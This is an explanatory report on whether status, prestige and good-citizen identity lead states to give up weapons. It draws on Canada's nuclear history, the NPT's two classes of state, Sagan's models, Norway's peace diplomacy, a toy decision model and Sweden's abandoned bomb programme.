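# Status, prestige and good-citizen identity as motives for giving up weapons

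## What status, prestige and good-citizen identity mean

Governments usually cite security and cost to explain which weapons they keep and which they do without. Some scholars and officials add that a state may give up a weapon, or decline to build one, because doing so raises its standing among other states or because its leaders think of their country as one that does not have such weapons. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, which far fewer countries have built than could have. The question now arises whether these motives could also lead governments to hold back from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A government that did so would be forgoing a technology that itself brings prestige.

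On 26 May 1978, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament that Canada was the "first country in the world with the capacity to produce nuclear weapons" to choose not to, and "the first nuclear-armed country to have chosen to divest itself of nuclear arms". *Pierre Trudeau and the “Suffocation” of the Nuclear Arms Race* (Meyer, 2016) quotes the speech from the UN's verbatim record. Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, suspects that Trudeau led with these credentials because he was about to advise the superpowers and knew this might look presumptuous. Trudeau proposed a "strategy of suffocation" with four parts: a complete ban on nuclear tests, an end to flight tests of new strategic missiles and other delivery vehicles, a ban on making enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons, and a limit on spending on new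 strategic nuclear weapons, which would then be cut.

The nuclear arms Canada was giving up were American, and it had not yet given them all up. Trudeau acknowledged that Canada was still replacing the nuclear-capable aircraft assigned to its forces in North America. US nuclear weapons stayed on Canadian soil until 1984, according to *Canada*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, repeats a version of Trudeau's claim in *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). The same page records that Canada sold uranium for military use until 1965 and that about 252 kg of plutonium, in used reactor fuel, went into the American weapons programme's stocks.

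### Status, prestige and reputation

Status, or standing, is a state's place in a ranking that other states recognise. A government cannot give itself status, and one state's rise tends to mean another's decline. Prestige is admiration for a particular achievement or quality. It can raise a state's status but often doesn't. Reputation is what others expect a state to do based on its past conduct, and it involves no ranking.

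Trudeau's speech brought Canada some prestige. A week later, Bill Barton, Canada's ambassador to the UN, reported that the address was among the two or three most important so far, and that even the Soviet and Polish ambassadors had expressed admiration. Barton was writing about his own prime minister, which makes his account less reliable. But an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper, the *Press*, headed *Small hopes for disarmament*, also called Canada's contribution one of the few hopeful aspects of the session. It added that the Canadian view "may not count for much" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

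Canada won admiration for its restraint but gained no status in the eyes of the superpowers. The American delegation found the proposed bans on flight tests and fissile material more specific than it wanted. The session's final document listed the suffocation package at the end, alongside submissions from 32 other states, and Meyer found little about the speech in American diplomatic cables of the period.

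Canada's reputation was a separate matter. The country had restricted its nuclear exports to peaceful uses since 1965 and belonged to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Any foreign ministry could have predicted in 1978 that Canada would not build a bomb, whether or not anyone admired Canada for it.

Writers do not all use these words in the same way. *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, an Institute for Advanced Study essay on why the bomb confers prestige, distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation. A country has quality if it is accomplished, and reputation if the members of its group think it is. It has prestige only if each member thinks that the others think so too. Beliefs about other people's beliefs easily become vague, and the essay argues that a clear public line keeps them definite. A nuclear test is such a line because there is no practical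 half-nuclear weapon. A search of historical databases found that aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners, space programmes and firsts such as climbing Everest had also brought countries prestige. Literacy and democracy lack such a line because they improve by degrees.

A country can't easily gain prestige by not building a bomb, because there is no single event that other governments can see one another applaud. Trudeau's insistence that Canada was first looks like an attempt to make up for that. Signing a treaty or dismantling a last warhead would give governments a clearer event to applaud.

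### The good international citizen

In this report, a good international citizen is a state that follows international rules and contributes to common causes beyond its immediate interest. Good-citizen identity is a belief among a state's leaders or public that their state is a good international citizen. This belief can guide policy even when nobody rewards the state for acting on it.

The phrase owes its currency to Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996. Writing in Alison Pert's book *Australia as a Good International Citizen*, Evans (2014) recalled having started to use it shortly after taking office, unaware of anyone having done so before. The international relations theorist Andrew Linklater took it into academic debate in 1992 with an essay titled *What Is a Good International Citizen?*

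Evans wanted an argument that would persuade a cabinet. He found talk of "Australian values" self-satisfied, and thought a charitable impulse was unlikely to last long in domestic politics. So he proposed that every state has a third national interest, besides security and prosperity, in "being, and being seen to be" a good international citizen. He argued that a better international reputation would bring economic and security advantages over time, citing "squeaky-clean Sweden", which had become one of the world's biggest arms sellers. He also expected reciprocity, since a government that takes its neighbours' problems seriously can expect more help with its own.

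Pert turned the idea into benchmarks, based on compliance with international law and commitment to multilateral cooperation. Governments have shown less interest. In Australia, John Howard's conservative government rejected the language, the Labor governments of 2007 to 2013 revived it, and it then fell out of use again. Evans conceded that the concept had not caught on much anywhere, and that nearly all governments still describe national interest as security and prosperity alone. He was still arguing for it twelve years later, in *Recapturing the decency dimension of Australian foreign policy* (2026). So even if good citizenship does move states to give up weapons, their statements of national interest will seldom mention it.

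### Being admired and being oneself

Evans's formula combines two motives, "being seen to be" a good citizen and "being" one, which can lead to different behaviour. A state that forgoes a weapon in order to be admired needs an audience, such as great powers, neighbours, a bloc or its own voters. It should act publicly, when that audience is watching, and lose interest if the audience stops caring or starts admiring the weapon. A state that forgoes a weapon because having it would not fit its idea of itself should hold to that choice even in private and without reward.

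Much writing on the subject does not distinguish a country's desire for prestige from its self-image. Brake (2017), in *North Korea and the ban treaty*, compares France and West Germany in the early Cold War. Both doubted that Washington would risk a Soviet nuclear strike to defend them. France built a bomb and West Germany did not, and Brake attributes both policies to a desire for prestige. The evidence on the German side, though, is that the war had led Konrad Adenauer's generation to value whatever most distinguished their country from Hitler's regime, which is at least as much about self-image as about other countries' approval. West Germany was also less free to choose than France, because it had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. It still sought more control over American ones within NATO and briefly explored a joint programme with the French.

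One difficulty with identity as an explanation is that a country can have several. Burford (2016), in *National Identity and Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy by Canada and New Zealand*, uses a common definition of a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Under this definition, a norm binds only those who see themselves as the kind of actor it applies to. Many Canadians see their country as a peacemaker, and the decision not to acquire the bomb is an important part of that image. But the officials who make security policy have almost always put first Canada's identity as a strong ally of the United States, and therefore as a supporter of nuclear deterrence.

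A policy adopted to satisfy an audience can also become part of officials' own identity, and may then continue after that audience is gone. New Zealand's government took up disarmament advocacy in the 1980s for instrumental reasons, in response to public feeling, and Burford finds that its officials later came to hold the anti-nuclear identity themselves.

Trudeau's motives were mixed. He had delayed his entry into politics in 1963 to protest the Liberal Party's acceptance of American nuclear arms, which suggests conviction. He also had to consider voters, particularly in Quebec, where anti-nuclear feeling was strong and a separatist government was in office. And he had enjoyed the West German politician Helmut Schmidt's praise for ending Canada's nuclear strike role in NATO. He was upset when the press suggested that the speech was a publicity gimmick.

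Neither motive fits the original Canadian case well, because Canada may never have made a decision about the bomb. In a conference paper, *The curious tale of the dog that did not bark*, Urban (2013) looked for any cabinet-level discussion between 1945 and 1957 of the advantages and drawbacks of a Canadian bomb and found none. In 1951 an American official suggested, perhaps not seriously, that Canada might like some bombs stored on its territory for its own use, but nobody seems to have followed it up. If the government never considered having a bomb, it cannot have given one up to win admiration. Identity could still have kept the option off the agenda, but from 1947 the same government was helping Britain towards a bomb, which would be odd if it thought the weapon incompatible with Canada's character. Urban's explanation is that Canadian leaders trusted the United States to settle any dispute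 with them peacefully, and so felt no need to balance its power.

The credit came later, and it has probably lasted partly because people remember the history incompletely. Jones (2026) writes in *Canadian Defence* that most Canadians today are unaware of their country's extensive involvement with nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

### Two classes of state

Standing from restraint is the status a state gains by being seen to forgo a weapon. It competes with standing from capability, the status that comes from having the weapon. The NPT, in force since 1970, has shaped that competition by sorting its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange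 the treaty offers them access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate towards disarmament.

Hamidi (2025) points out in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* that few treaties make their members legally unequal in this way. The cut-off date also permanently closed the higher category to other states, so India, which first tested in 1974, could not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The inequality was supposed to last only until the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. By 1977 T.C. Hammond, the Canadian official who drafted the first plan for the UN special session, was already listing the treaty's "discriminatory features" among the things to put right.

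The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, each with a veto. History does not support the idea that getting the bomb earns a state a seat. The UN Charter named the permanent members in June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, and India has tested repeatedly but has no permanent seat. Only China's case might encourage an ambitious government, since Beijing tested in 1964 and took over the Chinese seat from Taipei in 1971. Still, the exact match between the two groups makes the bomb look like a sign of rank, whether or not it ever helped a state gain that rank.

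Some leaders have sought recognition as a nuclear state without having nuclear weapons. In 2004 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, said that his country expected to join "the club of nuclear states" but denied that it wanted nuclear arms. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared Iran a nuclear state in 2010 because it had enriched uranium to 20 percent. Israel, by contrast, has a nuclear arsenal that it does not acknowledge. Hamidi concludes that recognition as a nuclear state is distinct from possession of nuclear technology, and that governments pursue the two separately. Non-nuclear status has also had its appeal, even though the NPT ranks it lower, and postcolonial states used the treaty's negotiations to establish a shared identity as non-nuclear countries.

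### What a state gives up

Renunciation is a state's public commitment to give up a weapon it has or has inherited, or not to build one that it could. The term covers acts that differ greatly in significance. Of the three leading cases, South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it had built, Kazakhstan gave up those it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Sweden chose not to build them.

A state that dismantles weapons it built itself, as South Africa did, loses the most. It gives up a working deterrent, the money it spent on the weapons and whatever standing they brought. It loses less if the threat that prompted the programme has gone.

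It is harder to judge how much a state sacrificed when it gave up inherited weapons, such as those the Soviet Union left in Kazakhstan. That depends on whether the new state could have launched the weapons, maintained them and withstood the pressure to hand them over. If it could not, it gave up bargaining power more than a deterrent.

A state that stops a nuclear weapons programme, as Sweden did, gives up the option of building a bomb. The sacrifice is larger if the programme was close to producing one, and larger still if the state has dangerous neighbours. It is partly reversible, because the scientists and reactors remain.

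Most governments lose nothing militarily by joining a ban on weapons they never sought, and joining hardly counts as renunciation for a country that could not have built the weapon. Brake describes the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt at the UN in July 2017, as "an exercise in collective status-seeking" that would not eliminate a single warhead. That description is too sweeping to fit every signatory, because a technically advanced state closes off a real option by joining, and an ally of a nuclear power may strain the alliance. For the rest, a signature is weak evidence of how much they value standing, because they gave up so little to get it.

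Canada doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It could have built a bomb but had no programme to stop, and the weapons it sent back belonged to an ally whose arsenal continued to protect it.

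## How giving up a weapon could raise a state's standing

A state can gain standing by giving up a weapon only if the governments whose opinion it values would think better of it without the weapon. In 1960, when France tested its first atomic bomb, many governments still saw the bomb as the mark of a great power. The American political scientist Scott Sagan argued in the 1990s that opinion had since turned against acquiring it, at least for states that did not already have it.

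### Sagan's three models

Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) challenged a near-consensus that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat and otherwise do without it. He called this view the security model. Under this model, a state whose rival gets the bomb has to find a deterrent, because no world government protects it. Strong states build their own bomb, and weaker ones rely on a nuclear-armed ally. If the threat fades, states no longer need the weapon.

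Sagan's domestic politics model explains nuclear decisions by the interests of groups inside the country. Scientists in state laboratories want money and interesting work, officers want the weapon for their service, and politicians want votes. If they form a strong enough coalition, they get their programme and justify it by whatever foreign threat is available. Restraint then depends more on who governs than on the threat. Argentina lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, which should have made a bomb more attractive, yet Argentina and Brazil moved away from nuclear competition during the 1980s. Sagan credits new civilian governments whose supporters, such as banks and exporting firms, wanted access to foreign markets.

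In the norms model, weapons are symbols. Sagan compares them to flags, national airlines and Olympic teams, which governments acquire because they think a modern state has to have them. Air Malawi, for example, was founded for this reason rather than as a cost-effective way to travel. A government could want a bomb for much the same reason. But if ideas about what makes a state respectable change, it could also want to be seen without one, so in this model a state can gain standing from restraint as well as from capability.

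Sagan attributes the change in what earned a state prestige to the NPT. In the 1960s a state that tested a bomb joined "the nuclear club", whose members were the leading powers. By the 1990s the states trying to join that club were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and respect came from joining "the club of the nations adhering to the NPT". In his account, this shift allowed Ukrainian officials to argue that giving up the country's Soviet weapons was the best route to international standing.

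Sagan thought that the new norm spread because the most powerful states backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty out of self-interest, rather than because the norm was persuasive. The British navy had similarly helped to enforce the ban on the slave trade. Although acquiring nuclear weapons had become disreputable, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept theirs without becoming pariahs. Newcomers could earn respect by abstaining, but France had no comparable reason to disarm. Sagan thought that its leaders were reluctant to stop testing in the mid-1990s partly because they still saw tests as symbols of French rank.

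### Britain, France and India

France is Sagan's main case of a state that built the bomb for standing. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France started a secret weapons research programme in December 1954, and the defence ministry authorised money for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat made France and Britain abandon their intervention in Egypt. The usual explanation is that this crisis convinced Paris it needed its own deterrent, but Britain already had the bomb and had to withdraw anyway. Sagan also lists seven other European countries that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden. None did, although most faced a Soviet threat at least as serious as the one France faced.

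On this account, France differed from its neighbours because it had recently lost its place among the great powers. It had been liberated in the war and counted among the victors, but it was losing its empire. Its first five-year plan, in 1951, aimed to ensure that it would "still be an important country" in ten years. President Charles de Gaulle later thanked a military strategist for sending him a book on French nuclear doctrine, and replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

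The comparison with the neighbours is weaker than it looks, because West Germany was bound by its 1954 promise to its allies. De Gaulle also made a security argument when he asked President Eisenhower in 1959 whether future American presidents would risk their own cities for Paris. The dates are better evidence because they rule out Suez as the origin of the programme, though they don't prove that French leaders wanted prestige.

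Britain used the bomb to keep a position it already had. In *Nuclear Reactions*, a study of how states behave once they have nuclear weapons, Bell (2021) argues that Britain used its own to reassure allies who doubted it could still come to their aid, to resist challenges and to act more independently of the United States. Bell's chapter is titled "Independence and Status", though the two are hard to separate in practice. Neither did much to help Britain withstand American pressure during the Suez crisis.

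In India, the admiration came from the country's own public. Indira Gandhi's government tested a nuclear device in May 1974, during a recession and a railway strike. A poll the following month found that 91 percent of literate adults knew about the test, and 90 percent of those were personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third. Nobody had asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their war plans, and the foreign minister got 48 hours' notice. Sagan uses the case to support his domestic politics model, but the pride found in the poll is also a clear example of prestige.

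It is less clear that the test raised India's status abroad. Canada cut off its nuclear assistance at once, which New Delhi was unprepared for. Rohan Mukherjee claims in *Ascending Order* (2022) that India's test "restored its status", but a reviewer of the book objected that he gives no evidence of a change in how other states recognised India. Costly bids for recognition rarely raise a state's status, whether the state builds nuclear weapons or adopts human rights conventions, according to a Peace Research Institute Oslo note on a book by the political scientist Marina Duque.

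Governments also differ in the kind of status they expect nuclear technology to bring. In *Spinning Yarns and Tying Hands*, a set of conference slides, Radzinsky (2015) separates leaders who see the technology as a way to join the group of modern states from leaders who see it as a mark of superiority. He places India before 1998 in the first category and France after 1960 in the second. Leading states may be able to win over a government that wants admission by inviting it into that group, but a government that wants superiority will probably listen only to credible people in its own country. Radzinsky proposes this but doesn't test it. If he is right, foreign praise for restraint would work only on some governments.

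### Imitating, competing or changing the scale

Social identity theory, from social psychology, offers an explanation of why governments care about rank. People take part of their identity from the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to be distinctive and to compare well with others. Larson and Shevchenko apply the theory to states in *Status Seekers* (2010), and their book *Quest for Status* extends it to Russian and Chinese foreign policy since the time of Catherine the Great.

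On this account, a state that is unhappy with its rank has three options. It can imitate the values and institutions of the states above it, hoping that they will accept it as one of them. It can compete by trying to match or beat them at whatever their rank depends on. Or it can try to persuade others to rank states by something else, at which it does well. Psychologists call these strategies mobility, competition and creativity.

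France was competing for status when it built a bomb. Renunciation can be a form of imitation or of creativity, depending on which states the renouncing state wants to be grouped with and what it claims about the weapon. A new state that joins the NPT because respectable states belong to it is imitating them. This imitation is odd because the highest-ranked members have nuclear weapons, and the newcomer is following the rule they promote for others.

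Pierre Trudeau's speech to the UN was closer to creativity, because it proposed a scale on which Canada ranked first and the superpowers near the bottom. Creativity works only if the states at the top of the existing scale accept the new one, and the existing scale suits them.

Larson and Shevchenko's own examples are great powers. In *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), they interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" as a way to raise Soviet status by promoting principles for a new world order, even as the Soviet Union retrenched and accommodated the West.

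Their policy brief *Prestige Matters* (2010) describes Russia's unsuccessful attempt to raise its standing through cooperation. In the 1990s Moscow had tried to compete with the United States by assembling a diplomatic coalition against it, but found no partners. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 Vladimir Putin tried cooperation. Russia shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia, and withdrew from a listening post in Cuba and a naval base in Vietnam. The United States did not treat Russia as an equal, invading Iraq without consulting Moscow and keeping a Cold War trade restriction in place. Russian forces entered Georgia in August 2008.

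Larson and Shevchenko attribute much of this to slighted status. Security concerns could also explain it, because NATO was expanding towards Russia in the same years, and nothing in the brief distinguishes between the two explanations. The sequence is at least consistent with the idea that a state that gives things up to win respect may stop if it doesn't get it.

Other scholars have doubts about applying the theory to states. Hymans (2002), who later studied how leaders' ideas of their nations shape nuclear decisions, saw enormous potential in it but warned that findings from psychology might not carry over to international politics. Steven Ward questioned the framework in *Lost in Translation* (2017). In *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics* (2019), he objects that scholars apply results about individuals to a state as if it were one person. He would ask how people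 with different personalities, interests and positions react to anxiety about their country's status.

Ward's objection matters a good deal for renunciation because the gains and losses fall on different people. Diplomats receive the praise at the UN, while generals lose the weapon and engineers lose their jobs. A country will renounce a weapon for status only if the people who gain prevail over those who lose.

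### Praise, shaming and moral authority

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001) that states influence one another socially as well as by bargaining, and that praise could change a government's behaviour. Other members of a group praise a government that follows the group's norms, which Johnston calls back-patting, and shame one that doesn't.

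The legal scholar Ian Johnstone (2021) explains in *Status as a Reward* that a government may want status because it leads to material rewards, because it helps the country's reputation, or because it is satisfying in itself and confirms officials' sense of their own worth. That satisfaction depends on public praise from a group that the state belongs to or would like to join, and it is greater when more members of the group give praise.

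A state can have more than one such group. Johnstone cites Courtney Fung, who argues that China sees itself as both a great power and a leading member of the Global South, and wants approval from both groups. The two groups will not always approve of the same things.

International institutions give others an occasion and a basis for praising a state's restraint. They publish reports and rankings, send inspectors and admit members, which lets a government show publicly that it has behaved well. An inspector's certificate, for example, makes restraint visible when it otherwise would not be.

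Social pressure can also make a state conform in public without being convinced. A government might renounce a weapon it would still like to have, and its restraint would then depend on continued approval. But Johnstone thinks that long membership can change what a state wants. Countries that apply to join the European Union for economic reasons may come to value belonging to it. In *Social States*, Johnston tested whether such pressures work at all by examining China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, including the nuclear test ban negotiations, and looking for cooperation that did not serve China's material power.

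Smaller states have more to gain from this kind of approval, because they can't compete with great powers in arms or wealth. *Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) argues that many of them seek standing as "good powers" instead. They compete with similar countries to be the most useful or principled, and look to the great powers for recognition. Norway, its main case, measures itself against the other Nordic countries, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

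Norway's foreign ministers have been unusually frank about what the country gains from peace diplomacy. Jan Petersen had criticised this work before he took office in 2001. Once in office, he found that his British and American counterparts, Jack Straw and Colin Powell, wanted to talk to him about Sri Lanka, where Norway was mediating. "Peace processes make us interesting", he told a seminar in 2002. "We need a few products like that." An earlier foreign minister, Knut Vollebæk, recalled agreeing to help with Haiti because the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had asked him to, which later gave him the chance to raise the issue of salmon. The foreign ministry's peace unit had about ten employees and a budget of $75 million a year.

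So Norway gained access through its moral authority and gave up little for it. Wohlforth and colleagues concede that the resulting influence is often hard to identify, and they found little sign of other states deferring to Norway. They also suggest that peace work may have improved Norwegians' self-image more than Norway's status abroad.

None of this involved giving up a weapon. When President Obama said in 2011 that Norway "punches above its weight", he was thanking it partly for its pilots' work in bombing Libya. A great power may value a small state's help in a war more than its example in disarmament. Obama also said the same of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines. Wohlforth and colleagues point out that the phrase cannot set any small or middle power apart if it applies to all of them.

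### A worked example

A small model makes it easier to see how these pieces fit together. Suppose that a state gives up a weapon when

(weight × regard, added up over all audiences) + material rewards > security value of the weapon.

Regard is how much better an audience thinks of the state for giving up the weapon than for keeping it. It is negative if the audience admires the weapon. The weight is how much the state's leaders care about that audience. Material rewards include aid, trade and the help with peaceful nuclear energy that the NPT promises. Leaders who would be ashamed to have the weapon can count as an audience of their own, and they always know whether the state has it.

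The numbers in this example are invented. A state cares how it is regarded by its own voters and by a bloc of rich countries it wants to join. If it gave up its weapon, the bloc's regard for it would rise by 10 points, but its voters' regard would fall by 5 because they are proud of the weapon. The state would also gain material rewards worth 3 points and lose security worth 5.

| Situation | Bloc | Voters | Material rewards | Total | Decision |
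|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state to renounce; leaders care more about the bloc | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | −5 × 0.4 = −2 | 3 | 7 | Gives it up |
| First state to renounce; leaders care more about voters | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | −5 × 0.6 = −3 | 3 | 4 | Keeps it |
| Fifth state to renounce; leaders care more about the bloc | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | −5 × 0.4 = −2 | 3 | 4.6 | Keeps it |
| Fifth state, when the bloc also shames states that keep the weapon | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 | −5 × 0.4 = −2 | 3 | 5.8 | Gives it up |

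The decision differs between the top two rows because leaders care most about a different audience in each. The threat, the money and everyone's opinion of the weapon stay the same. An election or a bloc's refusal to admit the state could change which audience leaders care about most.

In the third row, giving up the weapon becomes less remarkable as more states do it, so the bloc's regard falls by one point for every state that has already given it up. The fourth state still finds it worthwhile, with a total of 5.2, but the fifth does not, because the regard it would gain is now too small.

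Shame, unlike praise, grows as more states give up the weapon, because those that keep it stand out more. If a holdout loses half a point of the bloc's regard for each earlier renunciation, the fifth state gives up the weapon after all, and the process continues until the eighth. The process would not stop if shame grew as fast as praise faded.

*The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, points out that scholars use "status" to mean both a place in a ranking and membership of a club, and that the two can conflict. Nearly every state now belongs to the NPT, so joining hardly raises a state's rank, while staying out is conspicuous.

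In the top row, neither motive would have been enough by itself, since regard was worth 4 and material rewards 3, against a security value of 5. One historian could rightly conclude that the state would not have disarmed without aid, and another that it would not have disarmed without the hope of admiration. Real cases may well be like this, and if so, arguments over the "true" motive have no answer.

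The model simplifies by assuming a single decision-maker, which Ward objects to, and by holding the weapon's security value fixed, even though a rival's disarmament would reduce it. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the weights, so anyone who chooses them after the event can make the model fit any decision. A claim that standing mattered therefore needs evidence beyond the model's fit.

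### Signs that the motive is real

If standing moved a government to give up a weapon, historians should be able to find some of the following.

- Private documents from before the decision mention standing. Cabinet minutes, advice to the leader and diplomatic cables are worth more than speeches or memoirs.
- The government publicises the act. It invites inspectors, holds ceremonies, claims to be first and chooses a moment when the audience it cares about is paying attention. A government that only wanted to save money could stop quietly.
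- Its behaviour changes with its audience. The government becomes keener on renunciation when it wants to join a group that disapproves of the weapon, and loses interest when that group stops caring, even though the threat has not changed.
- Restraint outlasts the material rewards. The state stays without the weapon after the aid or trade benefits end and it could afford to rebuild.

If a state gives up a weapon quietly, that is evidence against a desire for admiration but not against good-citizen identity. A state could also care about its standing and still go back to the weapon when the money stopped, as the state in the top row of the table would if it could rearm cheaply.

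Sceptics will object that leaders cite prestige to justify a choice they made for other reasons. A government that has given in to pressure or run out of money would rather say that it has set the world an example. Sagan raised a similar problem with the security model. Leaders have an interest in claiming that their decisions served national security, and scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Inferring a desire for prestige in the same way would be no better. Leaders who wanted admiration might also well claim that they acted for security.

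Speeches and publicity can't show on their own that a state gave up a weapon to gain standing, because a government that had disarmed under pressure would publicise the fact too. Private documents are stronger evidence, particularly if they show officials citing standing to colleagues they had no reason to mislead, and the argument changing somebody's mind. Whom the leader consulted also matters. Sagan inferred that security was secondary in India's 1974 test partly because senior defence officials were absent from the decision. Similarly, if diplomats designed a renunciation and the treasury and the generals took no part, that would suggest standing was a motive.

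The most convincing evidence that a government sought prestige would be that it gave up something else to get it, for example by turning down a better financial offer because it came with less recognition. Petersen's change of mind is good evidence that prestige mattered in Norway's peace diplomacy, since he had opposed the policy and came to support it after seeing how other ministers responded to it. But if a government's papers mention only threats and money until the deal is done, and prestige first appears in the speech announcing it, the sceptics are probably right to doubt that prestige was a motive.

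## Sweden: from a weapons programme to disarmament diplomacy, and back under a nuclear umbrella

In the 1950s Sweden had the scientists, the uranium and, for a time, enough public support to start building a nuclear bomb. In August 1968 it signed the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it became one of the best-known campaigners for disarmament. Swedish diplomats campaigned against nuclear weapons for more than eleven years while Swedish scientists kept open the option of building them. This overlap makes it harder to argue that Sweden gave up the bomb in order to be a good international citizen.

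### A civilian programme that could make a bomb

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked the country's new defence research agency, the FOA, how Sweden might use the technology. The agency's first report on the question, in 1948, was encouraging. A weapons programme would need huge investment, but Swedish science was fairly advanced and the country had large deposits of low-grade uranium. Thomas Jonter, a professor of international relations at Stockholm University, has used the archives to reconstruct what followed, which he summarises in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019).

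The civilian power programme was to supply the plutonium for the bombs, so much of the equipment would already be in place if parliament ever voted to build them. Under a 1949 agreement, the FOA took charge of weapons research, while the government-controlled company AB Atomenergi would build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium from their used fuel. The engineers chose heavy-water reactors fuelled with natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself. This mattered because the United States strictly controlled nuclear exports. Such reactors also yield weapons-grade plutonium more easily than the light-water type that later became standard.

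By 1955 the FOA had concluded that Sweden could make a nuclear weapon once it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned for an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, which the military wanted mainly to use against an invasion, presumably a Soviet one.

When Sweden signed the NPT, it gave up a real option to build nuclear weapons, but it was not close to having a bomb ready. It never completed the production chain. Of its two heavy-water reactors, Ågesta served only civilian purposes and Marviken never went into operation. At the time of signing, Sweden still lacked a plant to extract plutonium, a secure supply of heavy water and aircraft fully adapted to carry the bombs.

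### Erlander plays for time

The public debate began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called openly for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives agreed, the Liberals tended to agree, and the governing Social Democrats were split. Their leader, Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured a Swedish bomb. He knew the subject unusually well, having studied physics at university, kept a physics professor as his personal adviser and talked to Niels Bohr about the military and civilian uses of nuclear research.

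In February 1956 Erlander persuaded his party's board to put off a decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about what production would involve, and that a Swedish decision to build would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers and probably encourage other countries to follow. Inga Thorsson, who chaired the party's women's federation, told the board that her organisation would oppose the bomb in public. She and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out.

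In 1958 Erlander's government drew up two research programmes, one for designing a bomb and one for protecting the country against nuclear attack. It recommended the second, saying it was too early to decide about the first, and parliament funded it in July. At the end of 1959 a Social Democratic committee, to which Erlander had appointed both supporters and opponents of the bomb, advised waiting until at least the mid-1960s and ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons. The FOA nevertheless went on studying weapon designs and estimating their cost, and Jonter judges that "protection research" was in practice a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if policy changed.

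The delay helped opponents of the bomb much more than supporters, although it was neutral on paper, since supporters could continue their technical work while opponents campaigned. Thorsson organised meetings around the country. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national action group, which barred communists from speaking on its behalf so that nobody could use them to discredit it. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. In 1957, 40 percent of the public wanted a Swedish bomb, 36 percent did not and 24 percent were unsure. By 1965, 17 percent wanted one and 69 percent were against.

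### Campaigning with the option still open

Östen Undén, Erlander's foreign minister, had opposed the bomb since the early 1950s. While Erlander kept the question open at home, Undén promoted disarmament at the UN. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) describes this as a "double-track policy". Sweden worked for international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but also wanted to be able to build its own if that effort failed.

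| Year | The weapons option | Disarmament diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Erlander begins to have doubts | Sweden joins the UN Security Council and proposes a moratorium on nuclear tests |
| 1958 | Parliament funds "protection" research | Undén presses for a test ban at the UN |
| 1959 | A party committee advises waiting until at least the mid-1960s | |
| 1961 | Erlander tells Undén that he now opposes a Swedish bomb | Undén proposes a club of states without nuclear weapons |
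| 1962 | Preparatory research continues | Sweden joins the disarmament committee in Geneva |
| 1965 | The commander-in-chief calls the decision political but still asks for research money | |
| 1968 | Sweden gives up the option | Sweden signs the NPT on 19 August |
| 1972 | The last research on weapon design ends | |

The proposal for a club came from work that Undén had assigned to Alva Myrdal, a sociologist, diplomat and prominent Social Democrat. States without nuclear weapons would join voluntarily. Myrdal and Undén were trying to found something like Sagan's club of NPT members seven years before the treaty existed. The United States and many of its allies opposed the plan, although Denmark, Norway, Canada and Finland gave it considerable support, according to the Swedish chapter of a report from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation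 and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025). The club was never formed.

In Geneva, Sweden was one of eight neutral countries on an eighteen-member disarmament committee. Myrdal's delegation specialised in the technical side of disarmament and pushed for a test ban. When the committee turned to the NPT, Sweden wanted two measures to accompany the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons: a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for bombs. The great powers resisted, and the non-nuclear states got only a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. Sweden had hoped for more but signed anyway. Pierre Trudeau was still asking the superpowers for both measures in 1978. Myrdal shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

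### Cause, by-product or reason not to go back

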